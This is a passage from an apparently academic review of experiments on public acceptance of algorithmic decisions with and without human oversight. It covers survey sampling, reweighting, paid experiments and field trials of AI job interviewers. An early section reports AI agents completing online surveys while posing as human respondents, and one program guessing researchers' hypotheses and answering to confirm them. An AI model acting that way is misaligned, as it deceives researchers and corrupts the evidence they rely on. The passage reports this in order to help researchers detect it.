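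For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The responses they flagged looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. They also found that differences in quality between human respondents were a much larger problem than agents. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. The researchers also selected people with high approval ratings, so their results are weaker evidence about samples recruited without that filter.

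Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also tested people they had verified in person, and 2.4 per cent of them failed. If the tests catch every agent, a failure rate of 6 per cent on Prolific therefore implies that about 3.7 per cent of participants were agents ((6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4)).

The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things, but all three found the problem to be far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. Survey instructions may also affect the result. Xu and Malkin found no use of language models among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI. However, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowdwork task in which up to 24 per cent of participants used a language model after being asked not to.

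Help from a chatbot probably affects written comments more than fairness ratings, since it is easier to click a number than to ask a chatbot for one. An agent, by contrast, answers every question. It may also distort an effect in a way that careless people do not, because Westwood's program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Suppose, with invented figures, that human review raises ratings by 0.4 points among people and by 1.2 points among agents. If agents supply 10 per cent of the answers, the measured effect is

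0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48

At 40 per cent, it would be 0.72, so the agents would nearly double the true effect.

Much of the evidence on human oversight is too old to be affected by machine-written answers. Lee, Kern and colleagues, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach published in 2022 or earlier, and Bansak and Paulson finished collecting data in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. A result based on MTurk answers from 2025 or 2026 deserves much less confidence unless the researchers show how they excluded machine-written answers.

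### When an unrepresentative sample biases an effect

Even if every answer comes from an attentive person, the sample may not be representative of the population. This biases the estimated average effect of human review only if the effect varies with a characteristic on which the sample and population differ.

In an invented example, human review raises fairness ratings by 0.6 points among graduates and by 0.2 points among everyone else. Graduates make up 60 per cent of the sample but only 36 per cent of the population. The average effects are

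Sample: 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.44

Population: 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.34

The study overestimates the effect by 0.10 points, which is the difference in the share of graduates multiplied by the difference in the effect (0.24 × 0.4). The surplus of graduates would not matter if review had the same effect on both groups, even if graduates rated every version one point higher than other people. Those higher ratings would, however, distort an estimate of how many people consider full automation unfair.

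Researchers can correct the result in the invented example by reweighting. They count each graduate as 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 of a person and everyone else as 0.64/0.40 = 1.6 people, which lowers the estimate to 0.34. Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, since 1,000 respondents with these weights provide about as much information as 806 without them.

Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the effect among non-graduates is 0.2 points for those who are comfortable with computers and 0.8 for those who aren't. The two groups are equally common in the population, but the sample includes only non-graduates who are comfortable with computers. The true average effect across the whole population is then 0.54 points. Reweighting moves the estimate further from it, from 0.44 to 0.34, because the weights give more influence to the non-graduates in the sample and can't make up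 for the absence of the others.

### Whether convenience samples give similar results

Coppock and colleagues examined 27 experiments that researchers had first run on nationally representative samples and then repeated on MTurk with the same procedures. They compared the effects within 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The national and MTurk effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15 per cent). When both effects were significant, they always had the same sign.

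The reason appears to be that most treatments affected different groups in much the same way. Within each experiment, group effects clustered around the overall average, so it made little difference who took part. The article describes the data as 101,745 survey responses, but the *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* reports that the analyses used 69,599 observations. The correction doesn't change any estimate.

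These results are reassuring for simple survey experiments in general but apply only partly to human oversight. The original studies date from 2005 to 2017, and most tested how a message or information affected social and political attitudes. Coppock and colleagues included no conjoint experiments like Wang and colleagues' and studied only Americans online. They also kept the treatment, outcome and setting the same, so the match doesn't show whether a described loan officer can stand in for a real one. MTurk may also have changed since then, given the recent figures on machine-written answers.

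The match also depends on effects being similar across groups, and there is evidence that preferences for human decision-makers differ across groups. Bansak and Paulson surveyed 9,030 American volunteers whom Qualtrics had selected to match the census. Respondents compared ten pairs of decision-makers who either granted bank loans or decided whether to jail defendants before trial. Each profile gave the rate of loan defaults or crimes and the rates at which the decision-maker wrongly rejected or jailed white and minority people.

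For about a third of respondents, every choice was between a human and an algorithm. The computer drew the performance figures for both from the same range, so neither performed better on average. Respondents chose the human more often than the algorithm, by 7.6 percentage points in the crime cases and 4.3 in the loan cases. In the crime cases, the gap was 4.5 points among Democrats and 12.7 among Republicans.

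Beliefs about how well humans and algorithms perform in the real world made a larger difference. Among people who believed that judges were both fairer and better at preventing crime, 63 per cent of choices went to the human, a lead of 26 points. Among those who believed this of algorithms, only 44 per cent went to the human, so the algorithm led by 12 points. The average result therefore depends on the mix of respondents. Replacing 20 of every 100 respondents who favour judges with people who favour algorithms would lower the human's average lead by 0.20 × 38 = 7.6 points, enough to eliminate it. Replacing 20 Republicans with Democrats would lower it by only 1.6 points.

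Matching a sample to the census may therefore not be enough, because the census does not record what people think of algorithms. But this calculation probably overstates the risk. Bansak and Paulson asked about beliefs after the ten choices, so some respondents may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they deliberately left out decisions that combine a human with an algorithm. People may differ less in how much they value human oversight than in how much they prefer a human to a machine.

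Other attitudes varied much less between groups. Respondents weighed the measures of performance in broadly similar ways, regardless of party, race or education. Results from an unusual sample may therefore generalize better if they concern how people trade default rates against wrongful rejections than if they concern whether people want a human involved.

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) also found differences between groups in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study by the research organisation RAND. Qualtrics provided 5,000 respondents, whom the researchers describe as representative of the US population, though this does not necessarily mean they were chosen at random. Respondents read about a rejected job applicant and a rejected claim for unemployment benefit, each decided by either a human or an AI system. They judged the AI more harshly, and the difference was generally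 larger among white respondents than among Hispanic and non-white ones. A sample with too many white respondents would therefore exaggerate the average penalty for AI. Like Bansak and Paulson, Treyger and colleagues did not test human oversight of an algorithm.

The best evidence on oversight from a probability sample remains the German study by Kern and colleagues. It found the same dislike of full automation as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study of American crowdworkers, so this dislike is not limited to people who volunteer for online surveys. The two studies agree less on whether a human does better with an algorithm than without one, but the sample may not be the reason, because the studies also differed in country and descriptions.

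### People who are judged and people who look on

A nationally representative sample can still contain very few people who are the targets of algorithmic decisions. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, Langer and Landers (2021) call these people "second parties" and observers "third parties". They warn that research on both groups may rely too heavily on vignettes for its findings to generalise.

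In Treyger and colleagues' scenario, the claimant is entitled to unemployment benefit, but the decision-maker rejects the claim and wrongly treats it as possible fraud. This resembles events in Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. A respondent who went through this can draw on experience that someone who has never claimed a benefit has to imagine.

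This is a sampling problem if human review affects people who have been refused differently from people who have not. Experience of refusal then matters in the same way as education in the invented example, but researchers can correct for it only if they ask respondents about it and know how common it is among the people they want to describe.

A large general sample may not contain enough people with the relevant experience. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 respondents have lost a benefit this way, that half of each group reads about human review, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.09 points for the whole sample but 0.42 for those 50 people, so the estimate for them would have to exceed about 0.8 points to be statistically significant. Researchers who want to know how claimants react should therefore recruit claimants directly.

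It is unclear which way experience would change the results. In Treyger and colleagues' study, people who had read about more AI decisions were more sceptical of the technology, especially if the decisions had seemed unfair. But the simulated interviews that Dong and colleagues cite suggest that experience can make people less critical of AI.

For some questions, observers are the right people to ask. Bansak and Paulson study the public as "observers and voters" and point to a 2020 referendum in which Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Most voters will never await trial, but they decided the policy for people who do. A legislator gauging public support for a human review requirement needs a sample of voters, while a bank that wants to know whether applicants would accept its procedure needs a sample of applicants.

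### Crowdworkers as decision subjects

Crowdworkers are also subject to algorithmic decisions. Platforms use software to determine which tasks workers can see, based on their approval rates, and to monitor them for suspicious behaviour. A worker wrongly flagged by the system can lose income. Crowdworkers are therefore well suited to answer questions about who should review rejected work or a suspended account, and some experiments hire them to do real tasks under such rules. Their experience is less relevant to a mortgage or a prison sentence, where far more is at stake.

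The usual recruitment filter also excludes many of the workers with the most relevant experience. Someone with 100 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent has had at most two tasks rejected. Researchers who want to know how crowdworkers feel about appeals would need to lower that threshold, though this may let in more careless respondents.

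## Comparing with experiments that pay real money

Some researchers have run real-consequence experiments, in which they hire crowdworkers or students for paid tasks and let a human or an algorithm decide what the participants earn. A participant who avoids the algorithm may lose money.

Many of these experiments compare a human working alone with an algorithm working alone. They can show whether people mind having a machine judge them, but not whether they would mind less if a human took part. Maria's bank already has an algorithm and has to decide whether to add a loan officer, so it needs evidence from experiments that compare an algorithm alone with an algorithm working with a human. Two of the five experiments discussed here make this comparison, and only one of those two tests it on decision subjects.

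### Applying for a job under four kinds of evaluation

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) tested both contrasts in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*. They recruited 1,191 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, with an average age of 44 and almost equal numbers of women and men. Participants first spent several one-minute rounds adding two-digit numbers. They then wrote a short application for a job doing such sums, describing their motivation and strategy and guessing how many sums they had solved.

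Each candidate belonged to a group of four, whose applications an evaluator scored from 1 to 10. Before learning any scores, candidates chose whether to apply for a job. Those who applied received £16 if they had the highest score in their group and nothing otherwise, while those who didn't apply received a guaranteed £4. A candidate with an average chance of coming first, one in four, could expect 0.25 × £16 = £4 from applying, the same as from not applying.

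Every candidate made this choice four times, in random order, for four ways of evaluating the applications.

| Evaluation | Who sets the final scores | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | An employer | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human decides on AI advice | An employer who has seen ChatGPT's scores | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| AI decides on human advice | ChatGPT, after receiving an employer's scores | 29.8% | 31.0% |
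| AI alone | ChatGPT | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Irlenbusch and colleagues recruited 600 people on Prolific to act as employers and paid them 40 pence for each sum that their top-ranked candidate had solved. Only employers who make the decision with AI advice provide human oversight in the strict sense. When ChatGPT decides with the employer's advice, the employer can influence its scores but can't change or reverse them.

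Fewer women and fewer men applied as the AI's role grew. Compared with human evaluation, evaluation by AI alone lowered applications by 4.6 percentage points among the 590 women (p = 0.010) and 3.2 points among the 601 men (p = 0.048). Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women, but the two drops differ by only 1.4 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

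Candidates may have avoided the AI because they disliked it or because they expected to lose. When asked afterwards, they predicted their lowest scores from ChatGPT alone. Women who had avoided competition in the arithmetic rounds, for example, expected an average of 6.6 from a human and 5.9 from ChatGPT, although ChatGPT gave them 6.2. A lower score does not necessarily mean a lower rank, since the evaluator may score everyone lower, but candidates may not have reasoned this way.

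Irlenbusch and colleagues found the same drops in applications after accounting for expected scores, but this doesn't rule out expectations as a cause. Their model included all four of a candidate's expected scores for each decision, so the scores were identical whichever evaluator the candidate was considering. They can help explain why one person applied more often than another, but not why the same person applied to a human and not to ChatGPT.

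### How much of the gap a human closes

The share of the gap that a hybrid arrangement closes is

(rate under the hybrid − rate under AI alone) / (rate under human alone − rate under AI alone)

When a human decides on AI advice, the result for women is (31.02 − 28.81) / (33.39 − 28.81) = 2.21 / 4.58, or about 48 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for each group.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
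| Gap between human alone and AI alone | 4.58 points | 3.16 points |
| Recovered when a human decides on AI advice | 2.21 points (48%) | 2.49 points (79%) |
| Recovered when AI decides on human advice | 1.02 points (22%) | 1.00 point (32%) |

Oversight produces nearly equal gains in percentage points for men and women. The men's gains are much larger as percentages, mainly because their gap was smaller to begin with. The point gains are more useful to an employer who wants to know how many more applications to expect. Out of every 100 potential applicants, about two more would apply if a human made the decision with AI advice, and about one more if a human only advised the AI.

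Irlenbusch and colleagues also examined which participants did not apply. In one arithmetic round, participants had chosen between 40 pence for every correct sum and a contest that paid £1.60 per sum to the best of four people and nothing to the others. Among the 406 women who avoided the contest, 23.4 per cent applied under human evaluation, 20.0 per cent when a human decided on AI advice, and 19.2 per cent under both arrangements in which ChatGPT decided. Having a human decide on AI advice therefore closed only about 18 per cent of the gap between human evaluation and decisions by ChatGPT for these women, compared with 94 per cent for the men who had avoided the contest. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI mainly deters people who dislike competition, and that human oversight does little to get the women among them to apply.

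This conclusion fits the men better than the women. In the regressions, evaluation by AI alone lowered applications by 5.4 points among women who entered the contest and by 4.1 points among those who avoided it, although the first estimate is less precise because fewer women entered. As a check, Irlenbusch and colleagues also measured competitiveness by whether participants chose, after the first round, to enter their result from it in a contest. By this measure, the drop was 9.7 points among competitive women and 2.5 among the others. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that AI evaluation deters some applicants than evidence of which women it deters.

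### Why a nonsignificant drop does not mean the gap has closed

Neither women (p = 0.175) nor men (p = 0.738) applied significantly less often when a human decided on AI advice than when a human decided alone. For women, however, more than half of the gap remained, so the nonsignificant difference does not show that a human decider solves the problem.

A regression that combines women and men puts the drop at 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

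−1.5 ± 1.96 × 1.1, or about −3.7 to +0.7 points

The drop under AI alone was 3.9 points. The interval includes both zero, which would mean the human closed the whole gap, and a drop of nearly 3.9 points, which would mean the human closed almost none of it. A p value above 0.05 is not evidence for either possibility over the other.

An equivalence test, like the one Wang and colleagues used for appeals, could show that the gap had closed. If a drop or rise of up to 1 point counts as negligible, the 90 per cent interval must lie between −1 and +1. It runs from about −3.3 to +0.3, so the arrangement fails the test, and it would fail even with a limit of 3 points. If the true difference were zero, an experiment of this design would need roughly 12,000 candidates for an 80 per cent chance of passing at the 1-point limit.

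Comparing the hybrid with AI alone is more useful for judging oversight than comparing it with a human alone. Irlenbusch and colleagues used human evaluation as the baseline, but their estimates imply that the share of candidates who applied was 2.4 points higher (3.9 − 1.5) when a human decided on AI advice than when AI decided alone. Each of their three comparisons with the baseline has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the comparison with AI alone is about equally precise, its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 4.6 points.

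This is reasonable, though not strong, evidence that having a human make the decision attracts applicants. When an AI decides with advice from a human, the corresponding gain is 1.1 points, with an interval from about −1.1 to 3.3, so the experiment can't establish whether a human who only advises makes any difference.

### Why 4 points and 27 points are not on the same scale

Drops of 3 to 5 points look small beside the conjoint experiment with job seekers, in which a human decider raised the probability of choice by 27 points. People may well exaggerate their dislike of AI when nothing depends on their answer, but comparing these two figures can't show that they do.

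The figures come from different comparisons. The drops of 3 to 5 points are between a human working alone and an AI working alone, while the 27-point difference is between an AI deciding alone and systems in which an AI contributes and a human decides. For this second comparison, the difference in the application experiment is the 2.4 points calculated above, so the contrast in size is even greater than it first appears.

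The questions also differ. Wang and colleagues' respondents had to take one of two systems, so even a slight preference could settle the choice. Candidates in the application experiment could apply under every kind of evaluation or under none. Let H be what applying is worth to a person when a human decides, A what it is worth when AI decides alone, and S the safe payment. If two systems are otherwise identical, she chooses the one with a human decider whenever

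H > A

But the human changes her decision to apply only if

H > S > A

Suppose that each of 100 people values an application 30 pence more when a human decides (invented figures). With a human decider, 33 of them value applying at more than £4 and so apply, including four who value it at between £4.00 and £4.30. All 100 would choose the human in a direct comparison. Yet if AI replaces the human, only those four stop applying, and the application rate falls from 33 to 29 per cent. The same preference can therefore produce very different results in the two experiments, even if nobody exaggerates it.

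The drop also depends on the safe payment. If staying out had paid 50 pence, many more people would probably have applied regardless of who evaluated them, and fewer would have been close to changing their minds. For Maria, the equivalent of the safe payment is her next-best option. If another bank offers similar terms, she may go there even if she only mildly dislikes automated decisions.

A drop of four points is also large enough to matter to an employer. In total, 396 candidates applied under human evaluation and 350 under AI alone, so the employer would lose almost one applicant in eight.

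The candidates had less at stake in each choice than the full £16 prize. Random draws determined whether the arithmetic or the hiring stage counted, then whether the hiring payment came from the written application or from the choice to apply, and finally which of the four kinds of evaluation counted. If each draw gave equal chances, any one choice had a probability of ½ × ½ × ¼ = 1/16 of determining a candidate's pay. This method prevents people from spreading their risk across several choices, but it also lowers the expected payoff of each choice. When candidates made each choice, the safe £4 was worth an average of 25 pence. A person who would accept an AI evaluation to get a salary might still turn one down when so little money is at stake.

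To measure hypothetical bias, researchers would have to give two randomly assigned groups the same choice and make it real for only one. Chlond and colleagues came close to this in the refrigerator study, but Irlenbusch and colleagues had no group that only imagined applying. Irlenbusch's experiment can be compared with the conjoint on the direction of the effect, which was the same in both, with people favouring a human decider over AI alone.

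### Two experiments with managers on Mechanical Turk

Two experiments on MTurk compare a human manager with an algorithmic one. Neither includes a human who oversees an algorithm, so they are only indirect evidence of what oversight adds. They still help check whether people dislike a machine's decisions as much in practice as in scenarios.

Dong and colleagues hired 504 workers to complete a 100-question personality test, which took about 15 minutes. Workers knew that either an algorithm or a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. Both applied the same criteria, such as whether a worker had given nearly the same answer throughout. The next day, 363 workers returned to hear the verdict, which Dong and colleagues had deliberately made wrong for about half of them, chosen at random.

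Workers took the test seriously at nearly the same rate under the algorithm (63.9 per cent) as under the researcher (64.3 per cent). The two groups did not differ detectably in effort, enjoyment, nervousness or sense of choice. Workers who took the test seriously but wrongly lost the bonus considered this unfair, but they rated the algorithm's procedure and verdict about as fair as the researcher's. Workers' willingness to take a similar job again also did not depend detectably on who had managed them.

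These results fit Dong and colleagues' argument that vignettes exaggerate negative reactions to AI managers. But no group read about the same test and predicted how they would react, so differences in the task or the sample may explain part of the contrast with earlier vignette studies.

In February 2023 another team invited 2,375 American MTurk workers to a three-wave experiment, and 1,502 completed the last wave. Workers first answered a survey that included questions about using algorithms in public policy. They then learned that the same employer had two further tasks, cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. The employer described the $3 task as suitable for people good at seeing the bigger picture.

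Three days later, workers who opened the invitation were told which task they had received and whether a computer algorithm or a team member called Danielle or Daniel had assigned it. In fact, the researchers had assigned the tasks at random, and the tasks differed only in name and pay.

Workers who believed an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied with their assignment (p < 0.001) and put less effort into the work (p < 0.05). They classified the comments somewhat less accurately, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Workers who left feedback made similar complaints about both decision-makers. One objected that an algorithm didn't know them personally, and another that Danielle had no idea who they were.

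Several days after the task, the workers answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer, about whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. There was no detectable difference in their answers according to whether an algorithm or a human had assigned their task, or whether the algorithm had given them the good task or the bad one.

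The researchers also varied the comments that workers read during the task, and those who read mostly favourable predictions about AI became more supportive of algorithms in government. These comments affected workers' opinions as citizens more than a disappointing decision by an algorithm did. A survey about public policy may therefore poorly predict how people behave when an algorithm makes decisions about them, even if it measures their political views accurately.

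### Why the two experiments disagree

Dong and colleagues found no difference between human and algorithmic managers, while the larger experiment found that workers were less satisfied and put in less effort under an algorithm. One reason may be statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. On the second day, Dong and colleagues had about 196 workers under the algorithm and 167 under the researcher, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 1,500 workers in two equal groups, there is the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, Dong and colleagues would miss it about half the time, and the larger experiment only about 3 per cent of the time.

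Dong and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which favoured no difference by at least 14 to 1 for wrongly treated workers' fairness ratings and for willingness to return. As in Kim's loan case, this is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one, so workers may still have mildly disliked the algorithmic manager.

Attrition is a less likely explanation. Dong and colleagues lost 28 per cent of their workers overnight, and the larger experiment lost 37 per cent of those it had invited. Such losses bias a comparison if the decision-maker affects who leaves. Dong and colleagues' workers knew from the start who would judge them, so those who most disliked the algorithm could have stayed away on the second day. The return rates, 74 per cent under the algorithm and 70 per cent under the researcher, give no sign of this, although similar rates don't rule out differences in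 who left. In the larger experiment, all workers received the same invitation and learned about the decision-maker only after opening it, so dislike of the algorithm could have made them quit after that point but could not have stopped them from starting.

The two experiments measured outcomes that have similar names but differ in substance. Dong and colleagues measured effort while the bonus still depended on it, so every worker had a financial reason to try hard on the test, whoever the judge was. In the larger experiment, workers knew their pay before they began the task, and extra effort would not raise it, so their effort could reflect how they felt about the employer. Dong and colleagues also asked about fairness, while the other team asked about satisfaction with the assignment. A worker might think an algorithm's procedure was fair and still be dissatisfied with the assignment.

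Workers in the larger experiment also stood to lose more, $2 instead of $1.30. Those who were rejected also heard that they were less suited to a task that required seeing the bigger picture, whereas Dong and colleagues' workers could lose their bonus only for supposed carelessness. The human managers differed too, since a researcher who applies fixed criteria is more like an algorithm than Danielle is.

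Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Sample size and the timing of effort are the most likely explanations, because both would make an effect harder for Dong and colleagues to find, while a difference of 70 cents seems too small to matter much by itself. Their null result is therefore compatible with a modest dislike of algorithmic managers. In the larger experiment, the result for satisfaction is more reliable than the one for effort, because only some of the several performance measures changed.

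### When the participant is the human in the loop

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared an algorithm with and without human involvement, but the participants were users of the algorithm, not people subject to its decisions. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how well American high-school students had done in a mathematics test. For each block of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew both sources were equally accurate on average. A good prediction could earn them up to 15 Swiss francs.

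In one condition, the algorithm's estimate automatically became the participant's final prediction, while in the other the participant could change it first. Participants chose the algorithm in 66 per cent of cases when they could not adjust the estimate, and about 7 percentage points more often when they could (p = 0.01). Each person made four choices, but the p value is close to what a test would give if it treated every choice as coming from a different person. Such a test would make the evidence look stronger than it is, although a regression that accounted for the round and participants' characteristics gave the same result.

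The 7 points measure a preference between two advisers, and participants in the second condition could adjust the human's estimates too. The result therefore suggests that people care more about controlling the final answer when the advice comes from an algorithm. It does not show how many more people would use an algorithm if the alternative were deciding alone.

That control made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentile points when participants had to accept the estimate and 18.0 when they could change it (p = 0.04). The loss is only about 3 per cent of the average error, but participants were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors (60 per cent) than those with smaller errors (64 per cent). When they did adjust an estimate, they changed it by an average of 9.6 points if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. They had no way of knowing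 which estimates were badly wrong, because they saw only the information the model had used and received no feedback.

Even so, participants who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions. Most of them also thought a human should nearly always monitor algorithms used for important decisions.

The increase in uptake applies more naturally to Maria's loan officer than to Maria. An officer may be more willing to use the bank's algorithm if she can override it, because she keeps control over her own work. Maria gains no such control, because it is the officer who can change the decision. So the bank can't use the 7-point increase to forecast how many more customers would accept its procedure. But if Maria accepts the procedure because she expects the officer to catch serious mistakes, the accuracy results give her a reason to doubt that the officer will.

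### Choosing an algorithm and liking its decisions less

The last experiment compares a human with an algorithm and includes no hybrid. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had 192 participants, nearly all students from Hamburg, earn tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test. They then paired the participants and let them choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. Each participant did this with six partners, and one of the six results determined their pay.

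Participants chose the algorithm over the human in about 64 per cent of cases. Chugunova and Luhan had expected the algorithm to attract people who feared bias. In some sessions, the human could see which of two paintings each participant preferred, and so could favour those with the same taste. This made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the algorithm, even among those whose taste differed from the human's.

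After making all six choices, participants saw the results and rated them on seven-point scales. Once Chugunova and Luhan accounted for how many tokens each person had gained or lost, ratings of satisfaction and fairness were each about a quarter of a point higher for a human's decisions than for an algorithm's. The difference in fairness is less certain, because it shrank by half and was no longer significant in an analysis that also included participants who had not been able to choose. In the 2022 working paper of the same title, Chugunova and Luhan had concluded that people judged the two kinds of decision equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's.

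Some of the dissatisfaction was due to this particular algorithm. It picked divisions at random, with probabilities taken from a survey in which 506 people had said how they would divide each kind of token. When one person had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other had earned none, for example, it left the tokens as they were about 76 per cent of the time and split them equally about 22 per cent of the time. Because it made a separate draw for each kind of token, 13 per cent of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the humans' decisions. Participants rated inconsistent decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

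Chugunova and Luhan had accounted for inconsistency, so it does not explain the remaining quarter of a point. But about 20 people made all the human decisions, so the result depends on that small group as well as on one algorithm.

The descriptions of the two decision-makers may explain why most participants still chose the algorithm. Participants read that the algorithm would apply what several hundred people considered fair, while the human was one stranger whom the researchers had asked to decide fairly. Some may have chosen the algorithm because they preferred the judgement of many people to that of one, rather than because it was a machine. In the British application experiment, where the algorithm was ChatGPT and the human was an employer with money at stake, people were less willing to have the algorithm decide. Experiments that pay participants still have the problem that choices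 can depend on how each decision-maker is described.

The students' choices and ratings also measure different things. The students chose before seeing any decisions, which is closer to Maria's position when she first applies to a bank. They rated their satisfaction with the decisions afterwards, which is closer to her position when she decides whether to go back, although the students had no chance to choose again.

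## Comparing with field experiments on real applicants

A job applicant who avoids an algorithm may give up the job, a much larger loss than the few pounds a crowdworker may give up. Field experiments show what applicants do in real recruitment. The six discussed here vary whether an AI interviews or evaluates applicants, or whether the employer mentions that it uses one. None of them randomly assigns applicants to either an AI that decides alone or an AI that a person oversees.

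### An AI interviewer and a human decision

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, and the experiment randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. A human recruiter interviewed applicants in the first group (13,557 applications). An AI voice agent interviewed those in the second (40,103) by telephone, following the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants in the third (13,396) could choose between the two. Jabarian and Henkel registered this design, under the title *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, the day before the first applications arrived.

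At the start of each call with Anna, applicants heard that they were talking to an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. In all three groups, a recruiter did review the interview, along with the results of a language and reasoning test, before deciding whether to offer the applicant a job.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI group and 8.70 per cent in the human group. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel link the higher rate in the AI group to more consistent interviews, which gave recruiters more useful information, and report that the people hired were no less productive. These results show that Anna was good at interviewing, but acceptance has to be judged by what the applicants did.

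Only about 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, although Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, an article from Jabarian's university, gives the figure as 3.2 per cent. Of the applicants who received an offer, 92.1 per cent accepted it in the AI group and 93.6 per cent in the human group. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3 percentage points to almost zero, so the company may have lost a few acceptances by using Anna. Among those who accepted, applicants in the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start the job.

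In a survey after the interview, applicants in the two groups rated its fairness about equally. Those who had spoken to Anna found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 against 6.0 per cent). Earlier studies were less favourable. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), they found that highly automated interviews differed from ordinary ones in perceived control, fairness and acceptance. The Philippine applicants may have been more positive because they had experienced the interview, or because they knew that a human would decide. Unhappy applicants may also have ignored the survey, since only 14 per cent of those invited completed it.

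### Why 78 per cent chose the AI

Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent chose Anna, the AI interviewer. A recruiter would decide in either case, so they were choosing only who would ask the questions. Their choice shows that people will talk to an AI when a human makes the decision, but not how they would react if the company removed the human.

Even as a preference between two interviewers, the figure may partly reflect how soon each was available. Anna was available at any hour, including immediately after the invitation, while a recruiter had to find time. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started a job, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours in the AI group and 12 in the human group. The mean waits were 13 and 46 hours, because some applicants waited a long time for a recruiter.

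If convenience explains the choice, Anna should have been less popular among applicants who had come to a recruitment centre in person, since they were already there. It was, with 69 per cent choosing Anna at the centres compared with 82 per cent of remote applicants. But the company also asked the two groups differently. At the centres, a recruiter asked applicants to choose. Remote applicants received an invitation, and if they did not respond in time, Anna called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Those who chose Anna could continue on the same call.

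Jabarian and Henkel did not vary convenience at random, so they can't say how much of the 78 per cent it explains. Most applicants at the centres also chose Anna, which suggests that convenience is not the whole explanation, although they might also have had to wait for a free recruiter. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 per cent had chosen Anna, compared with 77 per cent of those who expected to benefit.

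The time saved at the start did not last, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. As a result, the median wait from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 in the human group. Applicants probably did not know this when they chose, and they might choose differently a second time.

Applicants may also have picked the interviewer they expected to do better with. Those who chose Anna later scored lower on the language test (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6) and on the analytical test (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100). Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi have since used the experiment to study what an employer can learn from this choice. In their model, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises, they assume that applicants choose the method that will make them look stronger.

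The consequences depend on who understands that applicants' choice of interviewer is informative. If the company ignores the choice, applicants gain and the company hires more unsuitable people. If the company takes the choice into account without the applicants' knowledge, it makes better hires and weaker applicants lose. If both sides understand, weaker applicants are still worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random.

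The 78 per cent figure therefore reflects applicants' timetables and their beliefs about what will get them the job, as well as what they like. It is good evidence that an AI interviewer need not deter applicants, but much weaker evidence that they prefer an AI for its own sake.

### An AI interview as an extra hurdle

Another field experiment seems to show the opposite, because three quarters of applicants did not complete the AI interview. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied applications for a junior web development post on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four researchers work. They randomly divided 34,493 applications into two groups. Applicants in one group went straight to a recruiter, who looked at their CVs. The others were first invited to a 30- to 40-minute interview with an AI, which produced a report for the recruiter. Humans chose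 the finalists and made the final decision in both groups.

Only about 25 per cent of those invited completed the AI interview. The comparison group had no interview at this stage, so we cannot tell how many of the other 75 per cent objected to AI and how many would also have skipped a half-hour interview with a human.

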